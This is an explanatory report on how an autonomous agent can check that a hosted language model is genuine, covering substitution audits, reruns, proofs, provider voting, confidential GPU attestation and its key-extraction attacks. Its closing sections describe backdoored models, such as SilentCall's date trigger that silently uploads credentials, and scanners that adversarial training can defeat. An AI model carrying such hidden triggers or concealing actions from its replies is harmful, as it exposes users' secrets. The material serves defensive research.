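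| Benchmark scores | Compressed copies | Mostly similar; on one general knowledge test, 77.84 against 78.17 for the full Llama 3 70B |
| Exact comparison with a local copy, with random sampling off | Several APIs, 100 prompts | No exact matches |

The weak result for small models is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that the same test detected 8-bit compression well. The test's power may depend heavily on details of the setup.

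Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token, helped more. Small changes to the weights shift them, so comparing the values an API returns with those from a local copy of the model can reveal even compression. Cai and colleagues rated this the strongest software method, although different hardware and serving programs also shifted the values slightly. The method works only if the provider returns log-probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, and Anthropic returned none. A dishonest provider could also return genuine values only when it suspects a test.

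### Audits in 2026

Honest providers run the same model with different temperatures (settings for how random the output is), repetition penalties and default system prompts. A test that ignores these differences will flag honest providers, but allowing for them may make it miss dishonest ones. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, to allow for such settings. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test ever caught a provider that used a different model for 10% of its replies.

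Their own method runs each reply through a local copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising its tokens are:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider's choice of settings tends to shift the scores of a whole batch together, while a substitute model makes a few replies stand out. The method therefore picks the temperature that brings the batch's combined score closest to zero, then counts the replies with z above 3. It flags the provider if the count exceeds a threshold, which is five to eight out of 200 depending on the model and request type.

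On 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of replies came from a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. But when the older Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's own platform, replaced Qwen3.8-27B on longer replies, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even with a quarter of the replies replaced. The researchers, who work for TokenRhythm Technologies, were testing their own method.

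In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask the API for random digits and strings, much as in the example of the sevens. Their method, IRIS, needs only an endpoint that the tester trusts, not the weights, so it can compare a closed model bought through a router with the same model bought directly from its maker.

Researchers simulated a dishonest router by mixing replies from 17 models, most of them from different developers. For a typical pair of models, detecting the substitution took roughly 64 requests when the router replaced 5% of replies, 32 when it replaced 10%, and 16 when it replaced 20%. A stricter version of the test, which held false alarms to 1.7%, detected 30% substitution 85% of the time with 80 requests. The 85% figure excludes 54 of the 272 pairs because their models were too hard to tell apart.

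IRIS also found a difference between the two providers in 14 of 15 pairs serving the same open-weight model. Such differences can come from compression or low-level GPU code. But some providers are dishonest. Zhang and colleagues cite another team's survey of unofficial resellers, in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed a fingerprint test and one sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

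A provider can easily spot a request for random digits and send it to the real model. The method from Mei and colleagues works on ordinary prompts, so in principle somebody could recalibrate it for the agent's own traffic and test that instead. The provider would then have no separate test requests to recognize.

For agents, tool calls may identify the model better than text does. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools a model chooses in given situations with those a trusted reference chooses. It detected substitution in all 630 pairs of model versions it evaluated. Small changes to the prompt rarely altered these choices, whereas a provider's own system prompt could change the text enough to make an honest provider appear to have substituted the model.

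But a counterpart may not consider hidden instructions harmless. In the earlier formula r = F(M(s + h)), a test that tolerates different system prompts gives evidence about the model M and much less about the added instructions s. A provider could pass such a test while instructing the real model to favor A.

### One altered reply in a thousand

Suppose a provider alters a share p of its replies at random, and a check always recognizes an altered reply. The chance that n random checks find nothing is

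(1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1% and n is 1,000, the chance of a miss is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. An agent that makes one call every 30 minutes takes three weeks to collect 1,000 replies. Lowering the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 3,000 checks, or nine weeks.

Real checks are less reliable. If each one detects an altered reply with probability q, the chance of finding nothing becomes (1 − pq)^n, the general form Zhang and colleagues use. When q is 50%, 1,000 checks miss the interference 61% of the time.

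False alarms make detection harder. If a check wrongly flags one honest reply in 1,000, then 1,000 checks of an honest provider will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time, so the tester has to decide how many flags are too many. According to Zhang and colleagues, if p is the share of replies that are substituted, the number of requests needed grows roughly as 1/p when substitutes stand out clearly, but as 1/p² when they barely differ from real replies. Detecting 0.1% interference instead of 10% therefore takes about 100 times as many requests in the first case and 10,000 times as many in the second.

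These calculations assume that the provider interferes at random. A provider that wants the agent's coins can answer honestly for a year and then change the recipient in one large payment. Every test request will get a genuine reply, so no number of tests will catch the provider.

Testing the agent's real traffic hardly helps. If the genuine model would have named A one time in five, a reply naming A is not unusual. Because the provider has changed only one word, a statistical test has only one sample.

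*DiFR* (2025) points out that such tests check whether replies fit the model's usual distribution but don't tie a particular reply to a random seed, the starting number that determines the model's random choices. If the seed and everything else about the computation are fixed, the model has only one correct reply to each request, so a single altered word is enough to expose a change.

### Running the request again

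Rerunning a request on a GPU doesn't normally guarantee the same reply, because the GPU may add numbers in a different order, which can change how the results are rounded. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A difference that small can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

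Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a system from the blockchain company Eigen Labs that removes this variation. It fixes the type of GPU, the software versions, the order of additions and the seed. In the company's tests, 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs matched bit for bit. Runs on an older type, the A100, never matched those on an H100. The fixed order of additions made inference about 1.8% slower. For an enclave-hosted agent, the process would look like this:

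1. The wrapper signs a request that specifies the model, the software, the GPU type and the seed.
2. The provider runs the request, signs hashes of the request and reply, and publishes an encrypted copy of both.
3. For a limited time, anyone may challenge the result.
4. After a challenge, a committee of verifiers decrypts the copy inside enclaves, reruns the request and compares the bytes.
5. Unless at least two-thirds of the committee confirm the reply, the provider loses a deposit.

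A rerun can detect much more interference than a signed transcript can. The verifiers start from the agent's own request and the agreed model, so hidden instructions, a different model or a filter that changed the text would all cause a mismatch. The wrapper has to choose the seed, because a provider that chose it could try hundreds of seeds and return the reply it liked best, which would still pass the rerun.

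The deposit deters cheating only if a challenge is likely enough. If π is the chance of a challenge, G the gain from cheating and S the deposit, cheating loses money on average when

(1 − π)G < πS

For a gain of 35 coins and a deposit of 100, π must exceed 26%. With a deposit of 10,000 coins, 0.35% is enough. An agent that challenged every important reply would not rely on chance, but it would have to pay for the reruns.

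The challenge also comes after the reply, when the agent may have already paid A. Even if the provider then loses its deposit, the agent may not get its 5 coins back, because the deposit goes mainly to challengers and verifiers. A wrapper could hold large payments until the challenge period ends.

The provider has to adopt the whole system, and the verifiers need the model's weights. This suits open-weight models, but a company with a closed model would have to let other people's enclaves run it. It is also unclear whether the system keeps prompts from the provider. Alves and colleagues list the company running the model as never seeing unencrypted text, but in their protocol that company runs the request before encrypting it.

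### Checking parts of the computation

A verifier can also check samples of the work without repeating all of it. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which turns one large set of numbers into another. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider computes a short commitment to these intermediate numbers. The verifier chooses which layers to inspect only after the provider has made this commitment, so the provider can't adjust the numbers to suit the inspection. The provider then reveals some numbers from those layers and proves that they match the commitment, and the verifier recalculates them from the published weights.

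On LLaMA2-13B, this added 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) to the provider's inference time of about 10 seconds. The verifier needed only 12 milliseconds and no GPU, so a wrapper could check every reply. The method detected about 96% of the attacks in the main comparison and 90% of attempts to save money by running a 4-bit copy of the model.

Baser and colleagues state that this doesn't prove the whole inference correct. The verifier can miss errors that are in a layer it didn't inspect or are smaller than the permitted rounding error. In simulations where the attacker knew how the verifier chose layers, 4% to 11% of attacks changed the output and escaped detection, depending on the selection method. The scheme also needs a one-time setup, and anyone who learns the setup's secret values can forge proofs. The provider must publish the weights and add the commitment code to its serving software.

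### Zero-knowledge proofs in 2026

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every operation in the inference without revealing the weights, but it is still far too slow for large models in normal use. Baser and colleagues compared their method with zkLLM, a 2024 system. zkLLM caught every attack, but it took 803 seconds to prove the same 10-second inference, about 79 times as long as running the model. Checking the proof took about 4 seconds. Alves and colleagues estimate that a proof for a full language model takes minutes to hours, and they call the approach impractical for the most capable models.

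An agent that posts every half hour could wait 13 minutes for a proof if a model as weak as LLaMA2-13B were good enough for its work. A company with a closed model could in principle commit to its weights once and prove that every later reply came from those weights. A counterpart would then know that the model hadn't changed, but wouldn't know whether its maker had trained it to favor A.

### A vote among providers

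Instead of trying to detect a dishonest provider, a wrapper can outvote it, as in the two-out-of-three payment vote described earlier. If each of the three providers abuses its position with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do so at once is

3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance that something affects all three providers together, the total risk rises to about 103 in a million, nearly all of it from the shared cause.

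A common router is one such cause. Shared policies can also lead several providers to refuse the same payment, for example if their filters block similar subjects or one government orders them all to refuse it. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistake or be misled by the same trick in a stranger's post. Gao and colleagues found that models from one family, such as Llama, write more like each other than like models of similar size from other families, which suggests that training data matters more than size.

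Running one open-weight model at three providers protects against a provider that alters replies, but all three will share the model's faults. Three different models will have fewer faults in common but will disagree more often. If the two honest providers' models propose different payments, a dishonest third provider can cast the deciding vote, but it can't cause a payment that neither of them proposed.

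Alves and colleagues object that majority voting can't reliably detect rare, deliberate interference. This is fair if the wrapper compares providers only occasionally. If it holds a vote on every payment, a single dishonest provider gains no advantage by interfering rarely. The agent then has to pay three providers instead of one, and all three can read its prompts.

### What works on a closed model

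| Method | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? | What it needs | Can it deal with one altered reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Yes, against earlier replies or another endpoint | A trusted set of replies | No |
| Random-digit test | Yes, against another endpoint | A trusted endpoint | No |
| Surprise scores from Mei and colleagues | No | The weights and a GPU | No |
| Log-probability comparison | No | The weights, and an API that returns log-probabilities | Not if the provider falsifies the numbers |
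| Deterministic rerun | No | Weights for the verifiers, identical GPUs and the provider's cooperation | Yes |
| Commitments to internal states | No | Published weights and the provider's cooperation | Usually |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No, but the maker could offer it | The provider's cooperation and a long wait | Yes |
| Vote among providers | Yes | Several independent providers and short answers | Yes, if the others agree |

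Tests that work on a closed model can compare Claude served through a router with Claude served by Anthropic, or this month's Claude with last month's. They can't check Anthropic's own Claude against an independent copy, because every genuine copy comes from Anthropic. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to learn more about closed models by examining the summaries of their reasoning, but the provider supplies those too.

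Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to users could reliably catch a determined provider. They considered hardware attestation of the serving software the most robust solution, but model providers must agree to offer it.

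## What does confidential GPU inference prove?

A provider that uses confidential GPU inference runs its model inside an enclave that extends to the GPU. The model is still a separate service, but before sending a prompt, the agent can check which software will produce the reply.

### From startup to the first prompt

An ordinary enclave protects only the processor's memory. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, point out that the hypervisor could still read a model's weights and results in the GPU's memory. According to Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a protected mode that prevents this. The setup works like this:

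1. The host starts a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. The processor measures the software that loads.
2. The GPU starts in protected mode and signs a report on its identity, its firmware and its protection settings. The signing key derives from identities that NVIDIA embedded in the chip.
3. The virtual machine checks the report. It and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys to encrypt everything that passes between them.
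4. The serving software loads the model's weights into the GPU.
5. The virtual machine creates a key pair and requests an attestation from the processor. The free field covers the public key, a random number from the agent and the GPU's report.
6. The agent's wrapper checks both reports and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If everything matches, it encrypts the prompt to the public key.

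Bodea and colleagues include the GPU's report in the processor's attestation, which links the two chips. Without that link, a provider could show a genuine report from an idle GPU while running the model on an unprotected one.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, adds that a reset deletes the GPU's keys and wipes its memory before the host can see that memory again. Blackwell, the generation after the H100, also encrypts the links between GPUs (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). A model too large for one GPU needs this encryption to stay confidential.

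A counterpart can check the model service without contacting it, by verifying the wrapper's measurement and reading in the published code that the wrapper sends no prompt until the service passes the wrapper's check. This indirect evidence is only as good as that check. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests attested model services daily, notes that a verification tool from Phala reads verdicts from NVIDIA's and Intel's verification services without checking the signatures on them. A forged verdict could therefore pass.

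The wrapper also needs a rule for updates. The registry describes a client called hermes-agent that holds a fixed list of measurements for one vendor, NEAR AI. When NEAR AI changes its code, the client stops using the service until somebody reviews the new version and adds it to the list. An agent without an operator might then stop for good. A wrapper that accepts any version the provider signs would keep running, but the provider could install any code.

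### The weights need a hash of their own

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes serving software that works as a general-purpose loader. The loader receives encrypted weights and proves its identity to a key server, which then releases the decryption key. One loader can run many models, so its measurement is the same for all of them. No one could tell from that measurement alone whether the provider had loaded a model with 70 billion weights or one with 8 billion.

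The designer has to add a hash of the weights. One way is to write the expected hash into the measured settings and have the loader reject any file that doesn't match. Another is to have the loader hash whatever it loads and include the result in a signed report.

Otherwise, an attested service can substitute a model just as an ordinary one can. On 5 May 2026, hermes-agent requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI, which offered Qwen3.5-122B without announcing the change. The client detected the substitution by comparing the two names. NEAR AI may simply have redirected an old name to a newer model, but a wrapper that checked only the hardware would have accepted the replacement.

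A matching hash shows that the service loaded a particular file, but not how the model behaves. Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as their defense against models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by certain inputs. Attestation works against someone who swaps in a corrupted copy. If the maker trained a backdoor into the original, however, the expected hash would be computed from the backdoored model and would still match.

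### The provider's powers under attestation

In the formula r = F(M(s + h)), the serving code and its settings determine the added instructions s and the filter F, and the hash of the weights identifies the model M. How much the agent benefits depends on how much of this outsiders can inspect.

| What the provider might do | Open weights, published code | Closed weights, published code | Closed weights, closed code |
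|---|---|---|---|
| Add hidden instructions | Visible in the code and settings | Visible, but the maker could train the same bias into the weights | Still possible |
| Substitute another model | Removed if the agent checks the hash | Removed if the agent checks the hash, though outsiders can't inspect the approved model either | Still possible |
| Filter or rewrite replies | Visible in the code | Visible, though a closed filter model would hide its criteria | Still possible |
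| Read or log prompts | Removed if the code never exports them | Removed if the code never exports them | Still possible |
| Delay, refuse or stop | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible |

If the code is closed, an attestation proves only that the same unknown program is running as before. The attestation can still lock out the cloud company that owns the machine and expose an unannounced update. But the program could log every prompt or fetch new instructions from the provider every day.

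Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow for code that only the model's maker and the cloud company can read. Each could then check that the other hasn't planted anything in it. The agent's side, which owns the prompts, would still have to trust both, because it could audit the code only if it were open source. As with the wrapper, auditors must also be able to rebuild the program and get the same hash.

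Providers have to publish settings along with code, because a harmless program can read its system prompt from a file that the provider edits. According to the registry, an audit of Tinfoil, another vendor, checked for this and found that no setting under the operator's control could affect the prompt. RedPill did worse in May 2026, when one group of its models ran on a development image that let the operator log in remotely as administrator. The attestation covered the script that installed the operator's login key, so anyone who read the script could find the problem, but a client that checked only signatures could not.

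A provider that publishes its code but keeps its weights closed has fewer ways to cheat. In the earlier example, the provider answers honestly for a year and then redirects one large payment to A. If the agent checks the code and the hash, the provider can't swap the model or edit the reply when the payment is made. It would have to have trained the model in advance to favor A under some condition, such as a certain date or wallet address in the prompt. That takes much more planning than changing one word in a reply, and investigators might later find the behavior by examining the weights file.

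Attestation does not force anyone to provide a service. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a system from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, that lets a model's maker deny access to the model even on a customer's own servers. The maker encrypts the weights and releases the key only to hardware and software that meet its conditions. If the conditions change, the maker can withdraw access later.

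The power to interrupt replies can also give the provider limited power to steer the agent. The provider can't read an encrypted reply, but it can see the reply's length. Suppose the honest model would accept an offer from A 10% of the time, and an acceptance is longer because it includes a tool call. If the provider drops every short reply and the wrapper tries up to ten times, the chance that the agent accepts rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A wrapper can prevent this by requiring the service to pad all replies to the same length.

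### Closed models in late 2026

OpenAI has started testing attested inference for its closed models but hasn't made it generally available. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that on 25 November 2026 Sam Altman announced a trial with a small group of business customers. The service, Private Inference, keeps prompts and replies encrypted except inside what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", whose security customers are supposed to be able to verify independently.

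OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, test customers or launch date of Private Inference, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report. Without published code, Private Inference belongs in the right-hand column of the table. It might keep prompts from OpenAI's staff, as the company intends, but an agent's counterpart could not confirm that or rule out hidden instructions.

Anthropic has published research but no such product. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which accompanied its paper with Pattern Labs, the company said it was too soon to predict what features it might offer. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, now in beta according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), concern who stores the monitoring data and don't attest the model.

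Even if Anthropic built the system it described, the attestation might not cover everything that shapes a reply. In that design, an API server decrypts each request, processes it and encrypts it again before passing it to a small trusted loader, which runs the model. Anthropic says the API server's security is equally important but does not describe it. An attestation of the loader alone would prove that certain weights processed certain text, but the API server could already have added a paragraph to that text.

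Anthropic runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Google's TPUs. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) says the TPUs don't yet support a protected mode. The trusted loader is partly a way around this, because it can feed an accelerator without one. Anthropic would rely on its cloud suppliers to protect the data center and the hypervisor.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has gone further with a product it already sells. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that in September 2026 Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate deployment. Cohere plans to open the full serving stack so that independent auditors can check that the stack doesn't log, export or leak data. If Cohere opens the stack, Model Vault could move from the right-hand column to the middle one.

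*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as companies that already run private systems of this kind. Google's system, Private AI Compute, is hard to check. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open-source design for Intel processors and H100 GPUs, criticizes it for being closed-source and offering no binary for inspection.

Apple gives outsiders more to examine. In June 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute, which handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone, to Google's data centers. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026), the system combines NVIDIA GPUs, Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says that Apple and Google built the models with technology from Google's Gemini family. Lugani and Narjala, who lead Google Cloud's confidential computing work, say in *Verifiable,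 private AI* (2026) that the two companies developed an open-source host stack so that others could verify it.

Apple Must's *Apple confirms Private Cloud Compute now works on Google’s cloud* quotes one of Apple's requirements, "non-targetability", which means that an attacker shouldn't be able to single out one person's requests. An agent would benefit from the same property, but its prompts could still identify it if the published code looked for its name or wallet address.

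Some listings make a closed model appear more private than it is. Phala, which sells access to models through enclaves, offers Claude Opus 5 with a "gateway report" from an Intel TDX machine. The report can prove what Phala's gateway does with a prompt on its way to the model, but it is not evidence about the servers that run Claude. The agent should therefore treat Anthropic's powers as unchanged.

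### Attested services for open-weight models

An agent that can use an open-weight model has several vendors to choose from. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* lists models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss families, and the company says customers can check each reply against an attestation report, a signed receipt and a hash of the response. Operators could also rent a confidential GPU machine and set up the service themselves. Google has released open-source software that connects a client to an attested model server so only the server can decrypt the prompts.

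The registry checks how much of this an outsider can verify, including whether the attestation is fresh, whether it covers the encryption key and whether the vendor exposes the GPU's report. In one daily snapshot, 1 of 22 entries passed all the automated checks required of it. Of the 21 entries that failed, 11 returned no attestation data, in some cases only because the server timed out or the vendor had removed the model, so the result makes the vendors look worse than they are.

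The registry's audits, which also consider back doors and how vendors announce updates, separate the services better:

| Service | Audit result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, used with hermes-agent | Passed the first stage | Changes to the code appear on a public blockchain, and the client rejects unknown versions |
| Tinfoil | Passed the first stage | The operator's settings can't affect the prompt |
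| RedPill, models on Phala's basic setup | Did not pass | The operator can log in to the machine |
| RedPill, models hosted by Chutes | Did not pass | Customers can't see the GPU's report or a hash of the configuration |
| Venice | Mixed | The result depends on which vendor runs the model, and Venice's instructions for agents omit the standard checks |

NEAR AI passed only because the client, hermes-agent, had its own strict list of approved measurements. At the time of the audit, NEAR AI's gateway had no such list. It verified that an enclave was running but not which program was in it, so it would accept any machine with up-to-date TDX protection as a model server. An agent's wrapper would need a list similar to the one in hermes-agent.

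### Omega

TEE_HEE's attestation covered the wrapper, while these services attest the model. Omega, which Bodea and colleagues presented in December 2025, covers both in one attestation report. It runs several agents and a language model service inside one confidential virtual machine with an H100 attached.

An agent in Omega has no direct network access. To use a tool, it sends a request to the surrounding platform, which checks the request against a written policy before passing it on. The policy can name the permitted tools, restrict their arguments and limit the number of calls, so it could enforce a five-coin cap even if the agent's code contained a mistake. The design uses the processor's privilege levels to stop the agents and the model service from changing the platform.

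After each task, Omega produces a report with hashes of the agent's code, the model, any add-on weights, the policy, the input and the result. A counterpart could check that a particular model, working under a particular policy, had produced a payment to A from a particular input. Hashing a model is slow (15.6 seconds in the tests), so Omega stores and reuses the hashes of unchanged parts.

Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols, to prove that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system that computed the result. The proof depends on the chip makers' attestations working. It does not cover outside tools, so a false price from a data feed could still distort the model's output.

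The prototype didn't separate the privilege levels as the design does, and the researchers tested it without the trusted boot that measures the platform as it loads. The tests therefore show that agents and a confidential GPU can work together at a reasonable speed, but not that the isolation holds under attack. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which has open weights. Running Claude or GPT this way would require Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the model's weights to the platform, and no maker of a leading closed model is known to have done this for a system like Omega.

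### Whoever holds the machine

Every signature in these systems can be traced back to a chip maker. Biderman and colleagues state that their client trusts NVIDIA and AMD, including both companies' firmware. They also had to trust Microsoft, because the confidential machines they rented ran closed-source virtual machine code.

An attestation doesn't normally show who has physical access to the hardware. In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that let someone with physical access to a server extract its signing keys using about $1,000 of equipment. WireTap worked on an older Intel enclave system, and TEE.fail extended the method to TDX. With the extracted keys, the researchers forged attestations that passed Intel's standard verification at the highest trust level. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay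 by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, summarizes the attacks and the replies to them.

A forged processor attestation would undermine the GPU check too. The GPU's report reaches the agent through the processor's free field, so a forger could attach a genuine report from one GPU while running the model on another with no protection. The wrapper would encrypt its prompt to the forger's key and accept whatever came back. Help Net Security notes in its discussion of OPAQUE's system that a signature can be valid whether the key was authorized or stolen.

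Intel and AMD both replied that their products don't promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD plans no firmware update, and Intel can't fix the memory encryption with one, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware. According to the essay, every blockchain network that relied on attestation and published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

The danger to an agent depends on who owns the server. A small provider that keeps its own machines has the access these attacks require, and is the party that the attestation should restrain. A provider that rents from Google, Amazon or Microsoft would have to get past guards and biometric locks, or recruit an insider. But Google doesn't sign a statement that a given TDX machine is in one of its data centers, so a counterpart can't distinguish it from a machine in somebody's basement. Microsoft and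 Amazon do sign such statements, though customers can't fully verify the underlying software at either company.

Intel has designed a way for a data center's owner to sign for particular processors, but hadn't released the tools when the essay appeared. Phala and other companies are building a registry called Proof of Cloud, for which people visit a site and confirm who controls the hardware. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* describes Apple's public ledger of every Google machine in the system. Apple can add entries to the ledger but can't rewrite old ones. Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, so one vendor's stolen key shouldn't be enough to compromise it.

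A reader of the Ritual engineer's essay asked whether this meant admitting that enclaves don't work and that people should just trust the big cloud companies. The engineer replied that the attacks need physical access, which those companies are good at preventing, but conceded that a government with power over the company remains a threat. That defense is fair for an agent with 100 coins, because few people would bribe a data center technician to get them, but it is weaker for an agent whose prompts a government wants to read.

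A vote among three attested services with different owners would protect payments against one compromised machine, just as a vote among ordinary providers protects against one dishonest provider. But it would make the prompt less private, because all three services would receive it. If an attacker has a one in a thousand chance of compromising each service, the attacker's chance of reading the prompt rises to about three in a thousand.

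## What changes when an open-weight model runs inside the agent's own enclave?

An attested model service still belongs to somebody else, who can update its code, withdraw the model or turn the agent away. An operator can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and deploying it together with the wrapper. The agent's own attestation then covers:

- the wrapper;
- the model's weights;
- the serving software that runs the model;
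- the fixed instructions, including the system prompt;
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature.

The prompt never leaves the enclave, so no outside company reads it, filters it or chooses the response r. In the formula r = F(M(s + h)), the attestation now fixes s, M and F as well as the wrapper, so the agent's next action depends only on the history h and on the random numbers used to pick the model's words.

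Running the model inside the agent's own enclave changes who can alter or stop it. NEAR AI could redirect DeepSeek-V3.1 to another model, but nobody can replace an in-enclave model without changing the agent's attestation. The host can still switch off the machine. Because the weights are already on the disk, an order like the one that removed Fable 5 in June 2026 would have to reach the host. A large model still needs a GPU in protected mode, as it would in an attested service, and a counterpart still has to trust the same chip makers.

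### What a counterpart has to check

1. Download the weights from their maker and hash them.
2. Rebuild the wrapper and serving software from source and compare the measurement.
3. Read the system prompt, the sampling settings and the list of tools.
4. Find out in the code where the random numbers come from.
5. Send the agent a fresh random number and check that it comes back in an attestation that also covers the weights' hash and the GPU's report.

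As with an attested service, the startup measurement may not cover the model's weights. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the measured server therefore adds a hash of the weights to the attestation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a similar system that runs models of 7 to 9 billion weights on a TDX machine and an H100. It hashes the weights once at startup and, for each reply, signs a hash that ties together the weights, system prompt, input and output.

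The hash also has to belong to the right file. Many people run compressed copies of the original weights made by a stranger, who could have tampered with them. If the operator names the compression program and its settings, a counterpart can repeat the compression and compare hashes.

Randomness needs care because a host that can restart the agent from a saved state could make the model choose again until it pays A. Drawing fresh random numbers inside the enclave doesn't prevent this. The wrapper can instead compute the seed from a secret key k and the history:

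seed = Hash(k, h)

The same history then gives the same seed after every restart, and the same choice if the GPU's arithmetic is repeatable. The host could still delay a message to change the history, so the wrapper should keep exact arrival times out of the prompt.

### Trying the model out first

Anyone with the hardware can run the same weights with the same instructions. Before leaving 100 coins with the agent, a counterpart could test the model on 3,000 invented situations, including late bills, forged invoices and pleas from A for an advance. The agent will then make its decisions with the same weights that were tested, whereas a live provider could pass every test and cheat later.

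A counterpart without a GPU could rely on someone else's tests. *Attestable Audit* also describes an auditing program that runs benchmarks inside an enclave and certifies the scores for a particular set of weights. Jin and colleagues list earlier work that certifies performance, fairness and safety results in a similar way.

If the model passes all 3,000 tests, the counterpart can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.1% of similar situations. An agent that acts every half hour makes 17,520 decisions a year, so even that rate allows about 18 bad ones. The counterpart also learns little from the tests about situations that nobody thought to include, and the agent's real history may contain private messages that the counterpart can't reproduce.

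Open weights also let someone trying to steal the agent's coins test a million messages on a private copy of the model and send the agent only the one that worked. With a closed model, each attempt would cost money and might alert the provider.

### Habits that come with the weights

Whoever trained the model shaped its behavior before the agent existed, and an enclave preserves that behavior exactly. The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, and described the tests in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 combinations of added words and ran each prompt five times, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*.

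When prompts contained no politically sensitive words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code had vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for a Western open model that Lawfare mentions. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports that the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2% when the prompt placed the work at an industrial control system in Tibet. VentureBeat attributes the pattern to the weights and not to an outside filter, so moving the model into an enclave would not remove it. These results don't show that anybody intended the effect. If an agent used this model, a place name in a customer's address could lower the quality of its work.

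### A tool call that waits for a date

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden behavior in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in *SilentCall* by training them on pairs of conversations about software tasks. The conversations in each pair were identical, except that one had a system date in 2026 and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials.

With random sampling off, the trained models ran the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of earlier ones. Their replies never mentioned it. Across 18 benchmarks, the altered 8B models' average score stayed within 0.6 points of the original's, so a certified benchmark score would have been genuine but would not have exposed the attack. The attack usually worked once the training data contained about 1,000 poisoned examples.

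An agent running one of these models would have started leaking credentials on 1 January 2026, but it could have produced the same valid attestation that day as the day before.

A wrapper could leave the date out of the prompt, but Pallakonda and colleagues note that a region, an account or a topic could be the trigger instead. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) examines backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and also cites triggers split into small pieces across a conversation. A trainer could therefore target one agent by its wallet address, even though every user downloads the same weights.

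### How often audits succeed

Auditors can't realistically find a trigger by guessing, so they look for traces left when it was planted. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. Models with backdoors tend to repeat the examples used to plant the backdoor, often including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, collects the phrases that recur, and tests which ones change the model's behavior.

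The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to print a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had at most 14 billion weights, and the triggers were fixed phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with the original's and ranks each token by how unusually strong a response it gets from the changes. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. But the models were small, with fewer than 400 million weights, and Khilar also found ways to defeat the method. When the attacker trained the model to evade detection, the method found neither of two triggers,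 and the backdoor still worked every time.

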